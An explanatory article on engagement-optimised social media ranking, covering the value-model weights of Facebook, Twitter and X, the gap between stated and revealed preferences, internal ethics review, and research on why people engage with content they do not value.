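# Engagement-optimised ranking, stated social values and internal ethics review in technology companies

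## What engagement ranking, stated values and internal ethics review are

Engagement-optimised ranking orders posts, videos or products mainly by how likely a given user is to react to each one. Most large social media platforms order their feeds this way. Critics object that it can work against what users say they want, the interests of people who never use the app, and the companies' own stated aims. Technology companies also run internal ethics reviews, in which staff or appointed advisers examine a product or study for moral and social harm and then advise or rule on it.

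### Recommenders and ranked feeds

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from a search engine, which needs a query, while a recommender can suggest items without one and usually tailors them much more closely to the user. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, uses a broader definition that covers any automated system a platform uses to suggest information or to set its order or prominence, including in search results (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*).

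A feed is the scrolling list a user sees on opening an app, and in a ranked feed a recommender computes the order. Meta's explainer *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how this works for posts from friends, groups and followed pages. The system gathers the available posts, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Other models then predict how the user will respond to each post, and the system sorts the posts by a score based on those predictions.

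Engagement is the user behaviour that a platform records and predicts, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Angry and grateful replies both count. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, distinguishes engagement from other signals that people often confuse with it: retention (whether the user comes back), quality scores that are the same for every viewer, and survey answers. The paper also explains why the definition of engagement-optimised ranking needs the word "mainly". Predictions of engagement form the core of a typical ranking system, but the system often also contains hundreds of other terms and adjustments, some of which lower the ranking of material that people would click on.

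### From chronological to ranked feeds

Facebook launched in 2004 without a feed. Users who logged in saw personal notifications, such as how many people had "poked" them, according to the World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016). In 2006 Facebook added News Feed, which collected other people's updates in one place, and users hated it. At a briefing covered in The Next Web's *Facebook details ‘Story Bumping’ and other News Feed algorithms* (2013), Facebook staff recalled that the first group action after the launch was a protest against News Feed itself.

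Facebook began ordering the feed by algorithm in 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The age of the Instagram algorithm is here*. An early method, EdgeRank, scored a post on how close the user was to the person posting, what type of post it was and how old it was. By the time of the 2013 briefing, the company had replaced EdgeRank with a more elaborate method. It said it ranked posts because there were so many of them. Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager in charge, estimated that the average user had around 1,500 stories available a day.

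Other platforms kept chronological feeds for longer. Twitter had shown tweets newest first since 2006, and in February 2016 it began to place selected tweets at the top. A month later Instagram's *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016) announced a similar change, on the ground that people missed on average 70 per cent of their feeds. Instagram would order posts by the user's likely interest in them, the user's relationship with the person posting, and how recent they were. Reddit made a similar change in 2021.

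The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes the longer shift behind these dates in how feeds choose posts. Feeds first carried posts from accounts that a user had chosen to follow. Resharing then let posts spread well beyond the original poster's followers. In the purest version of the present model, which TikTok's "For You" page comes close to, the user's network hardly matters and the system shows whatever it predicts the user will engage with. Real platforms combine all three approaches, and Facebook users can still switch to a view that lists posts from followed accounts newest first.

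The volume of posts gives platforms a reason to rank them, but the choice to rank by engagement has more to do with how platforms earn money. Meta (2026) took $196.2 billion of its $201.0 billion revenue for 2025 from advertising, about 98 per cent, and lists its ability to "retain or increase users and engagement levels" among its business risks. The Christian Science Monitor's *To keep the network growing, Twitter revamps people's timelines* reported that Twitter in 2016 was courting advertisers who complained that their tweets got lost in the chronological timeline.

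Revenue is nevertheless an unworkable signal for ranking posts. Nobody can measure how showing one person a puppy photo above a headline one morning affected the year's advertising sales, that person's long-run happiness with the service, or civic life. According to the Knight essay, engagement is used instead because the system gets feedback on every post within moments, when the user reacts or scrolls on. Engagement is a proxy for those larger goals and can fail to track them. YouTube, for example, ranked by clicks until 2012, but creators responded with lurid thumbnails, and the company switched to predicted watch time.

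Experiments also gave platforms a reason to prefer ranked feeds. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent over three months fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues report similar drops elsewhere. The comparison groups in these tests had the full production ranking, including quality filters, so the figures measure the effect of ranking as a whole more than that of engagement prediction alone.

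In February 2018 a Facebook researcher all but switched off ranking for 0.05 per cent of users, and the company made more money from the unranked feed, according to a leaked result reported in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Immediate advertising income therefore cannot be the whole motive for ranking. More likely, ranking keeps people coming back, which brings in income over months and years. Stray and colleagues point out that advertising-funded services often choose content and advertisements with separate systems that have different objectives, which fits this explanation.

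### What people do, what they say and what they would choose

Suppose a woman on the bus home reads a stranger's sneering post about her town's schools. She writes three angry replies, checks for answers twice before dinner, and goes to bed wishing she had never seen the post.

Her revealed preference is what her choices seem to show she wants. By that measure she wants more posts like this one, because she spent more time and typing on it than on anything else that day. Her stated preference is what she says she wants when someone asks. If she takes a survey the next morning, she will say she wants fewer such posts.

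Her considered preference is what she would choose with adequate information, time to reflect and self-control, and it may differ from both of the others. If she learned that a filter strong enough to remove the sneering would also remove news of a vote on closing her daughter's school, she might decide to keep seeing the subject and put up with some sneering. Her survey answer was sincere, but she gave it without knowing what else the filter would remove.

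Platforms cannot observe considered preferences directly, so researchers tend to use stated preferences instead. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) do so explicitly in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They studied 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that the ratings service NewsGuard scored low for reliability. Because people may give researchers the answer that sounds respectable, the study also had participants build a feed for an imaginary person instead of for themselves. The study cannot show how common the gap is, because the researchers sought participants who had it and excluded four people who did not. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found evidence of a similar gap on Twitter, where users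 did not prefer the political tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm picked for them.

### Two senses of "stated values"

Stray and colleagues define values as what a person or group considers important in life, a definition they borrow from the field of value-sensitive design. In debates about feeds, stated values come from users, who express them by answering surveys or choosing among settings, and from companies, which publish missions and principles.

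Either can conflict with what a ranking system optimises. On the users' side, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let participants pick the values they wanted their feeds to promote and re-ranked their posts accordingly. The new order did not correlate with that of the engagement feed. In the engagement feeds, values with a personal focus appeared on average more than twice as strongly as those with a social focus.

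Meta lists among its principles that its services at their best "bring people closer together" and that it has a responsibility to keep people safe and prevent harm. It also lists its advertising model, on the grounds that advertising keeps the services free. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented a change to Facebook's ranking as a way to put personal connections ahead of viral news and video. That May a Facebook employee circulated a presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?". Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin later published it with other leaked files in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee accepted that usage drops at once wherever ranking is off, and answered the title's question with "probably". But the employee also argued that because a good ranking system hides the dull posts of distant acquaintances, adding another acquaintance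 has no downside, and a "friend" comes to mean someone who might one day post something interesting. If so, a feed tuned for personal connection was making connections less meaningful. This was one employee's argument, not based on any measurement of friendship, and colleagues disagreed in the comments.

Loose wording can hide such conflicts. Meta's account of the Facebook feed first describes the system as predicting what users will find "most valuable and relevant", and later as selecting what they are "most likely to engage with". In the example of the woman on the bus, those two descriptions fit different posts.

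A social good is a benefit shared by people beyond the individual user, such as an informed public or low hostility between groups. A feed could give every user exactly what they ask for and still damage a social good. The Twitter study found that ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content but might reinforce echo chambers, where people mostly see views they already hold.

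### Internal ethics review and its neighbours

In Data & Society's *Too Big a Word*, Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf call the staff who do much of this work "ethics owners". These staff typically sit between a company's lawyers and its product teams, and they serve on or coordinate boards that check whether products fit the company's publicly stated values. Some boards can stop a release, while others only advise. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, that approves the release of new AI models. It also describes expert reviews of AI launches, guided by the company's published AI Principles.

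Suppose a team wants to move posts with many replies higher in the feed. The legal department will ask whether the change breaks a law or invites a lawsuit, and compliance staff will check that the team followed the required steps. Content moderators remove or restrict individual posts that are illegal or violate the platform's terms, but a post that passes moderation can still reach millions of people through the new ranking. An outside auditor works for a different organisation and tests the platform against rules the company did not write. EU law requires very large platforms to have such an audit at their own expense at least once a year, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal. An ethics reviewer asks whether the change will set people against one another even if every post is lawful, and whether that is compatible with the company's stated values. Some of the reviewer's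 evidence may come from an integrity team, the platform staff who work to reduce harms such as misinformation, harassment and exploitation.

In practice these jobs overlap, partly because people inside and outside companies use the word "ethics" for different things. Moss and Metcalf identify four meanings: moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance. Outside critics mostly mean justice, and ask whether a business model is defensible at all. Moss and Metcalf think these are the questions that a technology company's internal resources, including its ethics staff, are least equipped to handle. They also warn that a careful process can produce a harmful result, as when a platform reviews its moderation decisions rigorously but still applies them unevenly. They still defend the procedures, because they see little chance of otherwise turning the critics' demands into anything a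 company could be held to.

Most changes to a feed also go through a much more routine examination, the A/B test, in which a company gives a changed product to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the old one. Because chance alone decides who is in which group, a sufficiently large difference between the groups is very probably an effect of the change. The Next Web reported that Facebook tested ranking changes on 1 per cent of users in 2013. One change, which brought unread older posts back to the top, raised likes, comments and shares on friends' stories by 5 per cent and the proportion of stories read from 57 to 70 per cent. A test typically runs for a week or two before the launch decision (the choice to release, change, delay or drop the product), though companies may keep a comparison group on the old version for six to twelve months. The length of a test can change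 its result. Cunningham and colleagues recount that when YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group. Designers also choose what a test measures, and clicks are far easier to count than hostility or regret.

An ethics reviewer who objects to a ranking change will therefore often be objecting to one with favourable metrics. This raises three questions. Does engagement-optimised ranking conflict with users' values, companies' stated values and social goods, and does the conflict matter morally? How do companies review their products for such conflicts? Do those reviews change what the companies release?

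## How a feed turns predicted reactions into an order of posts

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Its "For You" feed is therefore the easiest to trace from start to finish. Meta describes broadly similar stages in Facebook's feed.

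### From a pool of posts to a finished feed

When a user opens the app, the system looks up their recent activity and the accounts they follow, then gathers candidates, the posts that might appear. X (2026) describes two sources of candidates in a guide to the code it released in May. The first is a store of recent posts from followed accounts, and the second is a search through everybody else's posts. In the search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for each post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

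Next, Phoenix, a model X adapted from the Grok language model, estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it, muting its author or reporting it. The May guide lists 15 reactions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one reader's walkthrough of the larger body of code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions. A few are quantities instead of probabilities, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. A formula then combines the predictions into one score per post.

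Phoenix scores each post independently. X can therefore reuse the scores when a user refreshes the feed within three minutes, but the scores don't reflect repetition. If a user's favourite author posted eight times in one morning, all eight posts may score highly. X therefore re-ranks the posts. Under the August settings, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third about 44 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 per cent of their scores, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. A final step spreads out similar posts, which somewhat reduces predicted engagement.

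The system then selects 50 posts, more than the 35 it will show, so that it can remove any that break its visibility rules and still fill the feed. The rules are stricter for posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian account of the August code, explains that a post labelled as spam can still reach the author's followers while disappearing from everyone else's recommendations. The author still gets reactions from regular readers and notices only that new readers have stopped arriving. The system adds advertisements last, and may move ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears beside material the advertiser would accept.

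Finally, the system logs which posts it showed and how the user reacted. Each post shown, along with the user's reaction or lack of one, can become a training example for the next version of the model. Posts that nobody saw supply no examples, so unknown authors would tend to remain unknown. X addresses this by moving one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

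### The value model

The formula that combines the predictions is the value model. In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × pₐ(u, i)

Here u is a user, i is an item such as a post, and a is a kind of reaction, such as a like. pₐ(u, i) is the predicted probability that u will react in way a if the feed shows them i. The weight wₐ is a number the company sets for that reaction, and Σₐ means adding up the results for every kind of reaction. Weights for unwelcome reactions, such as reports, are negative. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the order of posts unchanged, so only the ratios between weights affect it.

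Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a reshare 5. Post A is a friend's photograph of a new kitchen. The model predicts a 0.20 chance that a user will like it, a 0.01 chance that they will comment and a 0.01 chance that they will reshare it. Post B is a quarrel about parking, and the same user's chances of liking, commenting and resharing are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02.

- Post A: (1 × 0.20) + (15 × 0.01) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.40
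- Post B: (1 × 0.05) + (15 × 0.05) + (5 × 0.02) = 0.90

The feed puts post B, the quarrel, first. If the company cuts the comment weight to 1, with the same user and the same predictions, A scores 0.26 and B scores 0.20, so post A, the kitchen, goes first. The two posts swap places at a comment weight of 2.5.

Choosing the weights therefore requires a judgement about what matters. A company can use records of behaviour to estimate how likely a comment is, but not to determine whether a comment is worth fifteen likes or one. It can settle part of the decision by experiment, for example by testing several sets of weights and keeping whichever brings most people back after three months, but choosing that goal is itself a judgement. Stray and colleagues argue that nobody designing a recommender can avoid this choice, because a system that selects content needs some account of what to select as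 well as what to avoid.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The ranking change that Zuckerberg presented in January 2018 rebuilt News Feed around what Facebook called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, said the purpose was to give people more opportunities to interact with those they care about. He wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict "which posts you might want to interact with your friends about" and show them higher. The change would favour posts that set off discussion in the comments. Mosseri warned publishers and businesses that they might lose reach, especially if people rarely commented on their posts.

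The announcement contained no numbers. Hagey and Horwitz reported them in 2021 in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked company documents. A like earned one point. A reaction (one of the emotion emojis), a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation earned five. A "significant" comment, a message, a fuller reshare or an RSVP earned thirty. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook used the points to measure how well the change was working and organised the feed to maximise them, so the weights in the ranking formula may have been somewhat different.

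The documents also revealed a motive that the company had publicised much less, which was staff's fear that users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were posting less about their own lives. Zuckerberg had presented the change as a sacrifice, correctly predicting that people would spend less time on Facebook. But in tests from August 2018, the change also slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Both motives could be sincere. In a training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

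The formula represented its aim poorly because a comment on a friend's request for advice and a comment in a row about race both counted as comments. According to one memo, material from close connections was more trustworthy and more meaningful to users, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the weight on reshares and comments outweighed this benefit. Part of the formula, "downstream MSI", could also raise a post in someone's feed because strangers further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. Integrity staff later proposed cutting this term back.

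### Twitter's 2023 weights and X's later releases

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, and a text file in the release gave the weights for predicted reactions. According to Social Media Today's list, the largest positive weight, 75, applied to the chance that the user would reply and the post's author would then engage with the reply. A reply on its own had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1, a like 0.5, and watching at least half of a video 0.005.

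Sources disagree on these published weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, gives a reply the weight of 27 reposts instead of 13.5. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that Twitter replaced the first weights with new ones, which could explain the difference. The difference could also come from confusing reposts with likes, since 13.5 is 27 times the weight of a like. CSMaP also notes that Twitter did not release the data or the predictive model's learned parameters, so outsiders could see how Twitter combined its predictions but could not reproduce them.

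PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released the code for a new system on 20 January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, had promised an update every four weeks. Researchers told Engadget that this release did little to explain how X works. The May release added a small trained model that outsiders could run, and its guide showed which reactions had positive weights and which had negative ones, but not how large the weights were. X published those figures on 13 August, along with the code it uses to train its model and the rules for hiding posts. Slashdot, quoting TechCrunch, reported that the codebase was now roughly 10 to 15 times its earlier size.

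The predictor has changed more than the formula has. helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* reports that the 2023 system relied on hundreds of features that engineers devised by hand. X says it has eliminated all of them. Phoenix instead uses the sequence of posts a user has liked, replied to and shared, and learns which patterns predict the next reaction. The value model is still a weighted sum, and people at X still set its weights and the multipliers for repeated authors and unfollowed accounts.

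| | Like | Reply or comment | Repost or reshare | Largest positive weight | Report | How the numbers became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1 | 30 if "significant" | 5 without text, otherwise 30 | 30 | none reported | Leaked documents, through Hagey and Horwitz |
| Twitter, 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 1 | 75, for a reply the author engages with | about −369 | Published code |
| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 20, for copying a post's link | −234 | Published code |

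(For the 2023 report weight, helloai speaks of a leaked file. CSMaP traces the other weights from that year to a file in the public release.)

Readers of the August code divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day X added an explanation of why this is wrong. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of people who already have. On average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term would subtract a little under half of what the like term adds. Without a very large weight, such a rare reaction would barely affect the ranking. For the same reason, a crowd cannot push a post down the feed simply by reporting it, and according to Antipov, X's system ignores reports for ranking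 purposes unless the post reached the person through their home feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is more cautious on this point, because mass reporting could still affect moderation or the model's training.

X has continued to adjust its weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from early December 2026, Mick lists five successive weights for the "not interested" button, from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and concludes that the penalty has grown. It has grown relative to most of the other weights, but not relative to the weight of a like, which rose from 0.5 to 0.708. A "not interested" prediction now offsets about 79 equally probable likes, down from 86 in August.

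### Where surveys, "see less" buttons and quality scores enter

The "not interested" button is one of several signals besides ordinary engagement that can affect the order of posts. Pressing it is still a recorded click, but it is much closer to a stated preference than a reply is. X predicts whether a user will press it, just as it predicts muting, blocking and reporting. If the negative terms for a post outweigh the positive ones, the system compresses the post's score into a narrow band just above zero, placing it below every post with a better balance.

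Some controls bypass prediction. In its 2018 announcement, Facebook reminded users that they could mark a page "See First" to have its posts always appear at the top. On X, muting a word removes every post that contains it before scoring begins.

The sum can also include predicted survey answers. A company asks a sample of users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict how other users would answer, and gives that prediction a weight. X's feed sometimes includes a survey in twelfth position. Companies can also use surveys to check the whole formula. Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, a few months after the MSI change, and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Because the points were meant to capture meaningful interaction, these answers were evidence against the formula that comment counts could not have provided.

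Quality scores, which are the same for every viewer, can block a post, as X's spam labels do with strangers' posts, or lower its score. They can also remove one term from the ranking formula. In November 2026 X introduced labels for posts that seem to fish for replies, and X says that predicted replies "are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline". Mick thinks this rule is already in force but could not confirm it, because the public code is missing one switch. The code also includes a rule, currently turned off, against a pattern X calls "negativity". It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70 per cent if the post drew more than seven reposts for every hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual.

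### How reactions train the model and creators adapt

The woman on the bus who wrote three angry replies to a post about her town's schools also supplied three training examples. They record that she replies to posts of this kind, but not that she regretted it. The model will raise its estimate that she will reply to the next sneering post, and the value model will multiply that estimate by a large weight, so the post will rank higher. If she replies again, the estimate rises further. This is why the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* calls data much more important than code. Two different algorithms trained on the same behaviour will usually act more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of behaviour.

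Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in an August 2026 post that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that the company had known angry replies were bringing users more of it. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes the post. In the study it covers, replies made up under 7 per cent of users' interactions, so a rare reaction was having a large effect. According to Bier, X responded in July with a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts. The published code instead multiplies the reply weight by four, adding 15 to the usual 5, when two people follow each other and the post is an original one. This favours arguments with friends over arguments with strangers, but it does not reduce the weight given to replies to strangers' posts. Bier also said that ragebait had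 fallen by an order of magnitude, but this cannot be confirmed from the code, which contains no record of what users saw.

One user's loop can also affect other people's feeds. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a small artificial news site that ranks articles by popularity, which is simpler than predicting each person's reactions. A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a "highlight", the site's version of a like or share, adds 1 + η. With η at 100, one highlighted click counts as much as 101 ordinary ones. A second setting, λ, controls personalisation: a click from someone in a different political camp is multiplied by 1 − λ. When λ is 1, those clicks count for nothing, so left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each have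 a separate list.

Readers on the site mostly clicked what was near the top and what agreed with them, and those with extreme views highlighted more. If a reader on the far left highlights an article, it jumps up the list that moderate left-wing readers also see. Some of them click it because it is near the top, and their clicks keep it there. In an experiment with hundreds of participants, strong settings for both features together led people to read more extreme and more polarised news than a neutral ranking did. The researchers tested the two features separately only in simulations. The experiment measured what people chose to read from a list of ten articles and did not look for changes in opinion.

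Creators also respond to ranking, and can do so deliberately. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new formula favoured divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. News videos and articles about self-care and animals struggled. He wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had its own reasons to complain, since its traffic had dropped 13 per cent in the first half of the year.

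Political parties gave Facebook's researchers similar accounts. According to a leaked internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, and attributed this to the algorithm change. Parties in Spain claimed that they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but "you use what works". These are the parties' own explanations, and blaming Facebook is easier than taking responsibility for their own insults. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society, but this came in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence, which could have caused a rise under any formula. The stronger evidence is that publishers and parties in several countries, with different interests, described the same incentive,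 and that Facebook's own data scientists found posts shifting towards outrage.

Platforms try to block the cruder tactics. When Facebook introduced the MSI formula, it was already demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. X's new labels for posts that try to draw replies have the same purpose. Publishing the weights makes these tactics harder to block. Soon after X published its weights in August 2026, Social Media Today advised brands that they could reach the most people by getting users to copy and reshare links. By December, X's code included a check for "copy link bait".

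## Why people engage with posts they do not value

A platform could aim to please its users and still keep showing them posts they wish they had never seen. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can happen, using a mathematical model that deliberately leaves out the profit motive. The platform in the model aims only to make users happy, but it can observe only what they do.

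### One user, two systems

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping that the host would move the bowl out of reach, and the host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would almost certainly have been right.

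In the model, two systems share control of the user's attention. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective, looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app at all. Whenever an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise system 2 gets the chance to leave. The notation is as follows:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
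- W is what the user would have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to system 1.
- T is the length of the session in items, and S is its net benefit to the user, as system 2 judges it.

A session has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v̄ − W from each. It has then had enough, but the user cannot leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Those extra items are worth nothing to system 2, and each one costs W. Writing E for an average over many sessions:

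E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, system 2 never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose W is 1 and v̄ is 3. Feed A has no moreish content. Feed B is the same except that three in four items appeal to system 1. Feed C also has no moreish content, but its subjects hold system 2's interest for longer.

| | q | p | Average session (items) | Net benefit to the user |
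|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Feed B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Feed C | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A platform that switched from A to B would see average sessions grow from two items to five and count the change as a success, even though the user's benefit had fallen by three quarters. Switching from A to C would lengthen sessions by the same amount but more than double the benefit. The platform therefore cannot tell from average session length whether a change has raised or lowered the user's benefit.

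If the platform keeps making feed B more moreish, sessions reach six items when p is 0.8, and by then the user's benefit is zero. If p rises any further, the user quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". This would baffle the platform, because every measurement had improved until then. They prove that when feeds differ only in moreishness, the one with the longest sessions always gives the user zero benefit.

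Engagement can also diverge from benefit when people are not acting on impulse, for example if they watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. But if nothing in the feed is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. Moreish items may also be more enjoyable, in which case the best feed includes some. In the model, engagement-optimised ranking is therefore a poor choice only for certain kinds of content.

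The model is also simple. It assumes that the mix of items stays the same throughout a session, that users can estimate fairly accurately what a visit will be worth to them, and that using the app does not change their tastes. How many real feeds resemble feed B has to be measured. Twitter's looked at least a little like it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that people spent more time with the engagement-based timeline but only slightly preferred its tweets.

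*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect ranking systems to drift towards feeds like B. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system that learns to predict behaviour will become best at predicting these quick reactions, whatever its designers intended. Lerman bases this argument on psychology and machine learning, and offers it as a framework for research.

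### Estimating value from behaviour

The platform in the model has data only on session length, but real platforms record dozens of reactions, some of which are better evidence of value than others. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to estimate these differences using three days of data on how people responded to Twitter's recommended notifications.

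One approach treats value as a latent variable, which can't be observed directly but influences things that can, as psychologists do with personality. V equals 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. The ranking system estimates the probability that V is 1 given everything the user did, and ranks items by that estimate instead of by a sum of engagement signals with hand-set weights.

Records of behaviour show which reactions tend to occur together but not which of them go with value, so they cannot supply this estimate by themselves. Milli and colleagues therefore had to assume how one reaction, which they call the anchor, relates to value. They chose the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value. Likes were the obvious alternative, but people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

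As a simplified example of how the anchor works, suppose that 2 per cent of people who do not value a notification press "See less often", and that nobody who values it does. If 0.5 per cent of the people who replied to a notification also pressed the button, about a quarter of the repliers did not value it. This works only if the chance of a press depends on whether the user values the notification, whatever else they have done; no other recorded behaviour depends on the press; and a press is equally strong evidence that the user does not value the notification, whatever they did before it.

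Starting from even odds, the Twitter model estimated the probability of value at 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video and 0.93 after a reply. These figures depend heavily on how the designers think the behaviours are connected. For example, people often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. When Milli and colleagues left that connection out of the model, the same data gave 0.32 for a click and 0.57 for a reply. Their method still needs human judgement to choose an anchor and a diagram of causes, instead of a list of weights.

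The high figure for replies looks doubtful for people who reply in anger. The model assumes that, among people who have opened a notification they do not value, those who reply are as likely to press "See less often" as those who don't. An angry user who stays to argue may not think to press it, and the model would then overestimate how much repliers valued what they saw. Milli and colleagues checked that the figures were in a plausible order but did not compare them with survey answers, although they list that comparison among the tests such a measure should face.

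### From "users engage" to "users want this"

Defenders of engagement-optimised ranking often argue that people engage with these posts, so they must want them. Written out in full, the inference needs four premises:

1. The user chose to engage.
2. The user knew enough about the post to judge it at the time.
3. The user engaged because they valued having the post in their feed.
4. A user who values one post wants more like it.

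Often all four are true. A man who reads and saves a long article on restoring a bicycle like his own would probably like another.

Anger can lead people to engage with posts they do not value. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* describes research in which Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz showed political posts to more than 500,000 Americans on Facebook. People were far more likely to react to or comment on posts that contradicted their beliefs. Mochon told PsyPost, in *The confrontation effect revealed*, that in some situations users were four times as likely to engage with content they disagreed with. OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of the journal that published the work, reports that outrage caused this effect across six studies, and that the outrage grew when the topic mattered more to the reader or the post seemed more threatening.

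A liberal who comments on a post supporting Donald Trump has usually chosen to do so and knows what the post says. She may even be glad afterwards that she replied. But her comment does not mean she wants more such posts, since people also respond to things they object to.

People who click on a headline out of curiosity do not yet know what is behind it, so the click cannot show whether they value it. Curiosity also leads people to look at things they expect to be unpleasant. For one experiment in *Choosing the negative* (2017), Oosterwijk showed 50 students pairs of small images for two seconds and asked which they wanted to see at full size. They chose scenes of violence or death involving several people over neutral pictures 62 per cent of the time, but chose close-ups of injuries only 43 per cent of the time and threatening animals 35 per cent. Oosterwijk cites a suggestion that morbid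 curiosity reflects "wanting" rather than "liking", which would explain how someone can keep clicking on things they do not enjoy.

Curiosity can also benefit the user. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, built a recommender that looks for items already partly familiar to a person, because people do not notice gaps in their knowledge of a subject that is entirely new to them. In an experiment on a large Asian video platform, it raised clicks, views and time spent, and the company has kept using it. Li and Tuzhilin see it as a way out of feeds that repeat what a user has already watched. They may well be right, but clicks and viewing time would probably rise whether or not the videos satisfied users' curiosity. An answer also ends the curiosity, so someone who wanted to know how one story ended does not necessarily want more unfinished stories.

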